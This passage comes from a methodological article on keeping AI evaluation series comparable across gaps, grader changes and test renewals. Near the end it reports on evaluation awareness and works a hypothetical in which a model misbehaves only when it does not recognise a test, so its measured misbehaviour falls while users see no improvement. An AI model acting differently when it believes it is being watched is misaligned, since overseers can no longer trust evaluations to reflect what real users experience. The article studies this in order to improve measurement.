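| Count them as refusals | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |

The choice of how to count errors can also make the refusal rate appear to change when it hasn't. If the filter became stricter and the next wave had 10 refusals in words and 40 errors, the true rate would still be 5.0%, but a group that dropped errors would report a fall from 3.1% to 1.0%.

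If Dai and colleagues had ignored error codes, they would have missed some refusals. GPT-4.1 refused only in words, while GPT-5 also returned errors, so GPT-5 would have looked even more permissive than it was. DeepSeek tended to refuse with an error when prompted in Chinese but sometimes apologised in words when prompted in English, so a larger share of its refusals would have been missed in Chinese. AI Watchman avoids this problem by including the error messages in its lists of refusal phrases.

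Keeping blocked prompts separate from other refusals is better still. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a test in which Microsoft's Azure service blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before it reached OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers counted this as a refusal but also labeled it as blocked by the provider's filter, so anyone studying the model without the filter can leave such cases out.

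A filter that blocks a prompt once may let it through on a second try. In an experiment described in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), OpenAI rejected four requests to its gpt-6-luna model as possible violations of its usage policy. The researchers resent each one and got a valid answer every time. They had planned not to count such rejections as attempts, but on October 29, 2026 they decided to record any later ones as refusals, without retrying. The change hardly matters with four cases, but in a long series it would make earlier and later results hard to compare, unless the researchers had kept the old errors and could relabel them.

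*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found a similar inconsistency at Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Its filter blocked one prompt ten times in a row after passing it twice. The prompts contained up to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, and a single unacceptable passage made the filter reject the whole prompt. By repeatedly dividing the text, the researchers traced the Moonshot block to individual passages in 105 requests. They accepted a block after one attempt but required three passes in a row before accepting a pass. This suits a search for the responsible passage, but it would inflate a refusal rate, for which each planned attempt should count once. AI Watchman sends one page per request, so a blocked passage affects only that page's result.

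Filters that detect refusals by their wording can also make mistakes. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of all 67 answers that its phrase filter had flagged in one dataset, of which 63 were real refusals. The filter was right about all 54 answers that opened with a refusal phrase, but wrong about four of the 13 in which the phrase came later. AI Watchman looks for its phrases anywhere in an answer, so it could flag an answer as a refusal when the model has faithfully copied a page that quotes someone saying "I'm sorry, but".

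Some studies leave refusals out on purpose. Nicholson excluded runs with errors or refusals when measuring how much answers vary. That probably made little difference, because the prompts covered topics such as haiku and vegetable gardens. On sensitive topics, excluding refusals would make a model that refuses half the time look more consistent than it is. *GMP* (2026), a test of how well models moderate harmful content, left several models out of its main analysis because they refused too often. Their refusal rates ranged from 12.7% to 93.8% on different parts of the test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly returned empty replies. The main results therefore describe only the models that refused less often. A company choosing a model for moderation would also need to know about the excluded ones.

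### Why the cause of a gap matters

Once the refusals are back in the data, the remaining absences are real gaps. What an analyst can conclude from the surviving results depends on why the others are missing. Statisticians use three categories that go back to work by Donald Rubin in 1976. Let $R$ record which results arrived, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ the data the group has, and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ the results it lost:

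| Missingness mechanism | Chance that a result is missing | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Unrelated to any of the data | $P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(R)$ |
| At random, given observed data | Depends only on things the group has recorded | $P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$ |
| Not at random | Still depends on the lost results themselves | Neither equation holds |

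Results lost to a power cut at the group's office are missing completely at random, because the power cut has nothing to do with how the chatbot would have answered. The remaining weeks are a fair sample of the year, so their average is unbiased, though less precise. But they can't show what the chatbot did in the week of the power cut.

Timeouts on long pages are different. Suppose that a series has 800 short pages, of which the model refuses 2%, and 200 long ones, of which it refuses 10%. The true refusal rate is 3.6%. If timeouts remove half the long pages, whatever the answer would have been, the other 900 pages have a refusal rate of only 2.9%. The group knows how long every page is, so it can correct this by giving the long pages their original weight:

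$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%$$

These results are missing at random in Rubin's sense, a confusing name because long pages are much more likely to be missing than short ones. The correction works because a lost long page is no more likely to be a refusal than a surviving long page.

No such correction is available when a result is missing because of what it would have shown. If a provider suspended a group's account just as the group's jailbreak prompts began to work, the gap would cover the weeks when the model was giving its most dangerous answers, and the results from earlier weeks would make the model look much safer than it was. Dropping blocked prompts causes the same kind of bias on a smaller scale.

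Analysts can check whether cases with missing results differ from the rest on recorded characteristics. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked some results. Kearns found no connection between the missing results and the models' size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes models that skipped questionnaire items. The researchers concluded from the pattern of skipped items that they were missing completely at random. Such checks can reveal bias but can't rule it out, because the missing values aren't available to compare with the recorded ones.

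When individual prompts fail, a group can resend a random sample of them within a day or two. Suppose 200 prompts failed and the group resends 50. If the model refuses ten of those (20%), compared with 3% of the prompts that went through the first time, the losses were clearly not random. The group can then estimate that the model would have refused about 40 of the 200. This doesn't work for a whole missed wave that nobody noticed for weeks, because the system may have changed in the meantime.

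### Filling a gap in one series

In the invented chart at the start, the refusal rate was 2.0% in week 4 and 2.2% in week 8, with nothing in between. The simplest treatment is to leave the gap visible. Many programs can't handle missing values, though, so people often fill them in. They either carry the last value forward or interpolate, which means drawing a straight line between the two neighbouring values:

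| Treatment | Weeks 5, 6 and 7 | The same weeks if week 8 had been 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap | – | – |
| Carry the last value forward | 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.0% |
| Interpolate | 2.05%, 2.10%, 2.15% | 3%, 4%, 5% |

In the last column, carrying the value forward produces a sudden jump in week 8, while interpolation produces a steady rise over four weeks. The group has no evidence for either pattern. Filled values also make the results look more precise than they are. If software treats all ten weeks as measured, the standard error of their average will be about 16% too small. Because filled values are smoother than real ones, the actual understatement is larger.

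Multiple imputation, another idea of Rubin's, keeps the uncertainty. The group builds a statistical model of the series and draws random but plausible values for the missing weeks. It repeats this to make several complete versions of the data, analyses each one, and combines the results. If $\bar W$ is the average variance within the $m$ versions and $B$ is the variance between their answers, the total variance is

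$$T = \bar W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Five versions of the invented chart might have ten-week averages of 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%. Each version alone has a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points, because it counts all 5,000 answers as real. The formula raises this to about 0.24 points, the same as the seven measured weeks would give on their own. Multiple imputation therefore avoids overstating the precision here, but it adds no information. It is more useful when the group has other data that help predict the missing results, such as the same week's answers from a second route to the model. The standard version also assumes that results are missing at random, given those data.

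Filling gaps with a language model can make results less reliable than leaving the gaps alone. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on survey answers that the researchers had deleted. When they deleted answers completely at random and ignored the gaps, their confidence intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. When language models filled the gaps without seeing any examples, the figure was between 54% and 76%. The intervals were narrower even though the estimates were less accurate. Adding ten examples to the prompt raised the figure for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 64% to 85%.

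A state-space model treats the true refusal rate as a hidden level that moves a little each week, and each measurement as a noisy reading of it:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level in week $t$, $\eta_t$ is its random movement, $y_t$ is the measured rate and $\varepsilon_t$ is the sampling error. Each new measurement corrects the estimate of the level, so when a week is missing, the uncertainty in the estimate grows by the variance of $\eta_t$.

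Suppose a long weekly series uses 500 questions to measure a refusal rate that is about 2% and typically moves by 0.3 percentage points a week. Just before a gap, the standard error of the estimated underlying rate is about 0.38 points. Over three missing weeks, it grows to 0.49, 0.57 and 0.65. Once measurements resume, the estimates can use data from both sides of the gap, and the standard error for the middle week falls to 0.41, compared with 0.30 for a week that the group measured.

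A state-space model gives a more realistic picture of the missing results than a straight line, but only if the level moves in small steps. Much of the evidence on deployed models suggests sudden changes instead. A state-space model fitted to quiet weeks would give almost no probability to a one-week rise to 20%.

### Bounds that assume almost nothing

A group can avoid guessing by calculating the lowest and highest averages that the missing weeks allow. If it has $n$ measured weeks with an average of $\bar y$, and each of the $m$ missing weeks must lie between $L$ and $U$, the average for the whole period lies between

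$$\frac{n\bar y + mL}{n+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n\bar y + mU}{n+m}$$

Suppose that a group measured 44 of the 52 weeks in a year and found an average refusal rate of 3%. A refusal rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the yearly average was between 2.5% and 17.9%. These bounds hold whatever caused the gaps. (They leave out sampling error, which the group has to add separately.)

The upper bound is so high because it allows for eight weeks in which the chatbot refused everything. If the group can show that the refusal rate did not exceed 10% in any missing week, the upper bound falls to 4.1%. It needs outside evidence for that limit, such as a smaller test that kept running or another group's results. The 44 measured weeks all had rates of 10% or less, but that is not enough evidence, because the other weeks may be missing for a reason related to the refusal rate.

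Bounds are most useful when few results are missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, a group that had not saved its error messages couldn't tell whether the 20 errors were refusals. It could still report that the refusal rate was between 3.0% and 5.0%, which may be precise enough. But if a whole week of results is missing, the bounds for that week are 0% and 100%.

Whichever method a group uses, its public chart should mark estimates differently from measurements.

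### Borrowing from other models and tests

If many models have been scored on many tests, the existing scores can help predict missing ones. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) described the problem of missing scores in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, before most of the current work on deployed models. Systems often lack a score for an entire task because the task is too expensive to run or because the system or data are private. Researchers usually dropped the system or the task, which can bias the comparison.

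One method fills in missing rankings instead of missing scores. Suppose system A beat system B on a task and system C has no reported result. Three complete rankings are possible, with C first, second or last. C beats A in one of the three and B in two of them, so the method gives C a one-third chance of beating A and a two-thirds chance of beating B. It adds up these chances over all tasks to produce a final ranking. This is fair if C's result is missing for reasons unrelated to its quality. But if C's developer withheld a bad result, the method gives C credit it doesn't deserve.

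In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) present BenchPress, which predicts missing benchmark scores. They collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) existed. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in the complete parts of the table of scores. The first number roughly measures general ability, and the second separates strengths in different kinds of task.

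BenchPress first rescales the percentages to spread out scores near 0 and 100. It then predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the overall average, $a_m$ reflects how well the model does in general, and $c_b$ reflects how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms match the model's particular strengths, $u$, with what the benchmark rewards, $v$. To test it, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, so half the predictions were further off than that. BenchPress can also estimate which predictions are reliable, and for the most trusted fifth the median error was 1.8 points.

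The researchers could test BenchPress only on published scores. Popular models and benchmarks are over-represented among these, and about four in five came from the models' own developers. Predictions could be considerably less accurate for obscure tests or for results that a developer chose not to publish.

There is some evidence from other fields, though it is mixed, that this kind of gap causes problems. *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for completing tables often work well when values are missing at random but poorly on real data, such as film ratings, where popular films have far more ratings than others. One standard method did badly on the film ratings and on step counts from a health study, but another, SoftImpute, did about as well as the methods the researchers prefer. Their only test with language models used gaps they had created themselves.

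Imputation can be a reasonable convenience in a large study with few gaps. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of prompts that could stand in for 35 full benchmarks. Of the 1,106,964 results they planned to collect from 18 models, 47,521 (4.29%) were missing, partly because some model versions were no longer available. They filled most of the gaps with a neural network trained on the other scores. For models set aside for testing, they used each model's own average.

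If each result is scored from 0 to 1, losing 4.29% of the results can change the overall average by at most 4.29 percentage points. The effect on a single model's average could be much larger. Each model had 61,498 prompts, so if all the missing results had come from one retired version, that version would have lost 77% of its scores. Using a model's average assumes that the missing prompts were about as hard as the others.

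None of these methods is precise enough to fill a gap in a refusal series. An error of 4.6 points is larger than the refusal rate of any system in AI Watchman's 2025 results. BenchPress has one undated score per model and benchmark, so it can't represent a model that changed after release. A group could build a similar table with a row for each model each week, but the table would still miss temporary changes that nobody recorded.

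For example, if AI Watchman had lost the wave that recorded GPT-5's brief rise in abortion refusals, interpolation would have put the refusal rate for that wave at 0%. Estimating from OpenAI's other systems would also have missed the rise, because the moderation filter did not change and GPT-4.1's refusals peaked a week later.

The limitation applies to any way of filling gaps. Two histories, one with a temporary rise and one without, can leave the same recorded results. A method that uses only those results must give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

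### How withdrawn models distort comparisons

When a model disappears from a series that covers several, the average can change even if no remaining model does. Averaged equally across AI Watchman's five systems, the refusal rate in 2025 was 2.5%. Without GPT-4.1, which had the highest rate, it would have been 2.2%. A chart of this average would therefore show an improvement on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4.1. To avoid this, a group can compare only the models present on both dates or give each model its own line.

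Rankings are harder to protect, because a withdrawn model can affect the positions of the models that stay. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and estimates the chance that it beats model $j$ as

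$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

This makes it possible to rank two models that were never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. But the inference requires similar conditions throughout and enough votes to connect all the models. Chatbot Arena's users changed what they asked over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

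Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Most votes were about the first kind in the first half of the simulation and about the second kind in the second half. D was removed at the halfway point, so B's rating still reflected its early wins, and the two were no longer compared once most votes were about the task where D was stronger. B and C ended up too high in the ranking, and A and D too low.

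In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 votes, the researchers limited which models could be compared with each other. The resulting ranking put four of the seven in the wrong places, but the ranking was correct when any two models could be compared. These simulations show that withdrawals can distort a ranking, but the researchers chose the models' strengths themselves, so the results can't show how wrong Chatbot Arena's actual ranking was.

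Withdrawals were common. Of 243 public models on Arena's leaderboard, Singh and colleagues counted 205 that the site had almost stopped showing to users by spring 2025, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 87.8% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the study's other claims but not these counts, and promised to mark retired models explicitly.

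The two sides disagree more sharply about scores that were never published. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and release only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta before the launch of Llama 4. The missing scores were withheld because they were lower, so the published ones are likely to be too high. In one of the study's simulations, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objects that this figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish the score of every version tested, which would let outsiders check the size of the effect.

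## How can a series be rejoined after a gap or a change of test?

A group that restarts its tests after a gap will usually run the same script, but that alone doesn't make the new results part of the old series. The model that grades the answers may have changed. The chatbot may now refuse in words that the script doesn't look for. Some topics may be out of date. If the questions were public, developers may have trained newer models on them. Any of these can raise or lower a score even if the chatbot treats real users as it did before.

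### Changes to the scoring rules

AI Watchman takes its refusal phrases from each model's first wave, so it counts a later refusal in new wording as an ordinary answer. A group that finds such wording should add it to the list and run the longer list over every stored wave. Using the new phrases only on later waves could make the refusal rate jump simply because the list had grown.

The retry rule for over-long pages, which Dai and colleagues introduced on August 15, 2025, is harder to correct for. In GPT-4.1's first wave, before this change, the refusal rate was 5.3%, or 2.0% without the refusals that cited length. Under the new rule, the rate would have been between these figures, because some retries also end in a refusal. GPT-4.1's rate in September was 3.9%, within that range, so comparing the waves can't show whether the model had become more or less willing to answer.

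However, in every wave since August 15, the model answers the full page before the software retries. If the researchers saved those first answers, they can count refusals by both the old rule and the new one. The old count would continue the original series, and the difference between the two would show how much the retry changes the count.

### Linking by overlap

An overlap is a set of answers scored with both the old and the new instrument. Suppose a group uses one model to grade another's answers from 0 to 100, and the average before a gap is 60. After the gap, the old grader is no longer available, and a new one gives the new answers an average of 70. The group still has the old answers, so it runs them through the new grader, which gives them an average of 66.

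| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 60 | – |
| New grader | 66 | 70 |

The old answers are the same in both rows, so the difference of 6 points comes from the grader. One grader produced the whole second row, so the difference of 4 points comes from the chatbot:

$$70 - 60 = (66 - 60) + (70 - 66) = 6 + 4$$

If each of the new grader's averages has a standard error of 2 points, the 4-point change has a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$. Its 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5, so the group has not established that the chatbot changed. Even if the group collected an unlimited number of new answers, the standard error of 2 from the old answers would remain, and a 4-point change would only just be significant at the 5% level.

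Comparing the answers question by question can help more. If both waves used the same questions and the scores on them have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error falls to about 1.4, which would make the 4-point change fairly clear.

If the old grader still works, the group should use it to fill the empty cell too. A score of 64 would mean a 4-point improvement on both graders. A score of 58 would mean that the chatbot had got worse according to the old grader and better according to the new one. No conversion could settle that disagreement, so people would have to read the answers.

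*QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, used an overlap of this kind. A Gemini grader relabelled 150 answers that it had labelled a day earlier, and its labels shifted. A Claude grader repeated its earlier labels on 95.3% of the same answers when deciding whether each one endorsed a biased statement. The shift in Gemini's labels was probably caused by the program used to access Gemini, which had updated itself overnight and now added about 520 tokens before each prompt. The researchers kept the program at one version and rescored the affected comparisons on a single day, using samples of 150 answers to represent the larger sets.

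### Replacing the grader

Newer graders are not always stricter or better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successively larger Qwen3 graders and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of answers. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a reliable gain in accuracy.

A more detailed test comes from Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Forty-eight of these were anchors, items kept fixed so that the two versions could be compared, and some of them had known flaws. The wider pool contained 300 others, though the Qwen and Gemma figures below use only 220 of them. The differences are in standard deviations:

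| Replacement | Change on the anchors | Change on the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each proposal. The averages don't show this failure. The model could still tell good computer code from bad, so a grader that works on one kind of answer may fail on another.

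Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial gradings before a new grader scores anything important. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the group can correct for the shift. If the new grader ranks the answers differently, the group has to rescore the old ones. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the group shouldn't use it. However, adjusting the whole scale removed less than 8% of the disagreement between versions about individual proposals, so in a monitoring series a correction might fix the overall average but leave the lines for single topics wrong.

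Anchors can also reveal when a grader changes during a series. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes old, human-scored answers in with the new ones the grader scores. The monitored chatbot can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, and in 110 of 120 runs where the grader was given a stricter prompt. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. But a switch from one Gemini model to another is a large change, and a small update might be harder to detect. If the grader and the chatbot change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the grader.

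An unchanged grader can become less accurate too. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a grader that once agreed with people may stop doing so as the answers it receives change. Fixed anchors wouldn't reveal this, because the grader would go on scoring them as before. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out when the same grader scores answers from before and after a change, unless the change falls within its blind spots. After a long gap, people should therefore score a sample of new answers as well as the old anchors.

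### Anchor questions

When a group replaces part of its test, the questions it keeps can link the two versions. Suppose a group keeps 100 questions from a 500-question test as anchors. In the last wave of the old test, the model gets 60% of the anchors right. In the first wave of the new test, it gets 64% of the anchors and 50% of the new questions right. The new questions are therefore about 14 points harder than the anchors for this model, and the earlier model would have scored about 46% on them. Later waves can be compared with that estimate, but with only 100 anchors, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 4 points.

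The method fails if the anchors change in difficulty. Suppose the model had not improved, but its developer had trained it on data that happened to include the answers to four anchors. The group would report a 4-point improvement that didn't exist, and every later comparison through those anchors would include the same error.

It helps to check each anchor separately and drop any that moves very differently from the rest. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that the anchors need to hold steady only as a group, so one that has become easier can offset one that has become harder. Leaks don't cancel out, because nearly all of them raise scores. If most of the anchors have leaked, they will move together and the check won't detect the problem.

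Shared models can link a series instead of shared questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question, so the models connect different parts of the test. A monitoring group could do something similar by running an open-weight model on its own computer in every wave. If the group keeps the weights, software and settings fixed, a change in the model's score must come from the instrument or from chance. New questions may eventually be too hard for an old model's score to be useful, so the group would need to add a newer model while the old one's scores were still useful.

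### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API, a free tool that scores text for toxicity, will stop working on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective's scores were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known set of prompts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the texts were the same. They also rescored the stored answers of 37 models on the HELM leaderboard, which was only about six months old. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Some models changed rank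 even though their scores had not changed.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised leaderboard maintainers to keep a control set of texts, rescore it every time they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the control scores change. This works only while the scorer still exists.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Before the shutdown, the paper released the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. It recommends using these scores only as a fixed historical reference, and basing new evaluations on human labels where possible or on open models whose versions don't change. A group can score the same texts with a replacement to see how the two tools differ. But those texts come from public datasets, so the difference may not be the same for the answers in the group's own series.

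Any group with stored chatbot answers should score them with both Perspective and the replacement before December 31, because it won't be able to create that overlap later. Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters of an answer, so the group should also run the replacement on copies cut to that length. Otherwise, the tools' scores could differ simply because the replacement scored the rest of the answer.

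Another company's free service could have the same problem. AI Watchman uses OpenAI's free moderation endpoint for its weekly moderation tests, but the endpoint's usual name, omni-moderation-latest, is an alias.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Linking also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

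$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its $\alpha_b$ to 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

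Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A took only an old, easy test and model C only a new, hard one. Their scores alone don't show which is better. If model B took both, its two results show how much harder the new test is, which makes A and C comparable. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of all possible combinations.

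On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.81$). The capability numbers also correlated with a separate measure, the length of software tasks that each model can complete ($R^2 = 0.85$). A test for sudden accelerations in progress was much less reliable. It found that capabilities had risen 1.95 times as fast since about April 2024 as before, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

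One number per model can't represent different strengths. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results, since splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

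Stitching is still useful when an index keeps changing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) required a long record of capabilities, but the index it calls AA's, apparently that of Artificial Analysis, had changed its scale at least five times under the same name. After such a change, the typical model's score was 56% to 88% of its previous value, so a model with 50 points might have dropped to 28. The paper linked scores on individual benchmarks instead.

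Stitching, like BenchPress, can't fill a gap in the record of one system's behaviour. It gives each model a single undated capability score, which can't show how the model changed over time, and some behaviours, such as how often a model refuses questions about abortion, are not capabilities.

### Fixed or renewed questions

If a group never changes its questions, any difference between waves comes from the system or the scoring. But fixed questions become outdated. Dai and colleagues chose their Wikipedia pages in June 2025, so the set won't include a page about a social issue that emerges in 2027. GPT models have also refused to repeat some pages because the pages described events after the models' training data ended. A newer model may know about those events and repeat the pages, which would lower the refusal rate even if the company's policy on sensitive topics hadn't changed.

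Public questions can also end up in training data. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, answer and score for every question in its own tests so that other people can regrade them. It keeps bots out of these logs to reduce the risk of a leak, according to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Leaks matter most for questions with a correct answer. A model trained on AI Watchman's Wikipedia pages gains no obvious advantage, although a company could train its model not to refuse those particular pages.

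Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and how often they do so can change between versions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor.

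Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 72% to 80%, its measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 2.8% to 2.0%, while users see no improvement. Nobody knows how often this happens. Kaplan found just as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but couldn't rule out an effect. New questions don't help if they look as artificial as the old ones, so a group would need prompts that resemble what real users write.

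Replacing every question each time, as NewsGuard does, avoids most leaks but makes editions hard to compare. Repeating a few false claims in each edition would link the editions, but those claims would get easier as debunkings appeared online.

A compromise is to keep some questions fixed and renew the rest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed anchor set to define the scale, and adds new questions when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. For a monitoring series, the group should keep the anchor questions secret and run new questions alongside the old ones for several waves before dropping any. Secrecy keeps the questions off the public web, although the provider still receives every prompt.

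### When to start a new series

A group can continue a series under the same name if the old and new instruments agree during an overlap to within a margin the group chose in advance. If they differ by a steady amount, the group can correct for the difference and join the two parts, but the chart should mark the break and show the uncertainty of the correction.

The errors from repeated corrections add up. If a group replaces its grader every year for nine years, and each correction has an independent standard error of 2 points, the corrections alone give the comparison between the first and last years a standard error of 6 points. Regrading all the old answers with the latest grader avoids this. At the price Li gives for a strong grader, about $0.0016 for a short answer, regrading a year of weekly waves with 500 answers each would cost about $41.

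The group should end the series and begin a new one if it has no overlap and can't create one, if the new grader ranks the answers differently and the old answers are lost, or if the anchors no longer agree with each other. It should also end the series when nearly every model passes the test, even if nothing is wrong with the scoring. If the provider replaces the model, the series for that model is over, but a series that follows the product can continue with a mark at the change.

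AI Watchman's approximation of ChatGPT should have such a mark in August 2025, when its model, its phrase list and its rule for long pages all changed. Dai and colleagues kept testing GPT-4.1 separately, so they can measure the effect of the new rule for long pages on a model tested both before and after the change.

Version numbers make such breaks easier to find. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that the research group EleutherAI gives every test in its evaluation software a version number. Contributors raise the number whenever a change makes new results incomparable with old ones, and they record the date and the reason. A monitoring group could do the same for its prompts, phrase lists and graders, and print the version next to every result.
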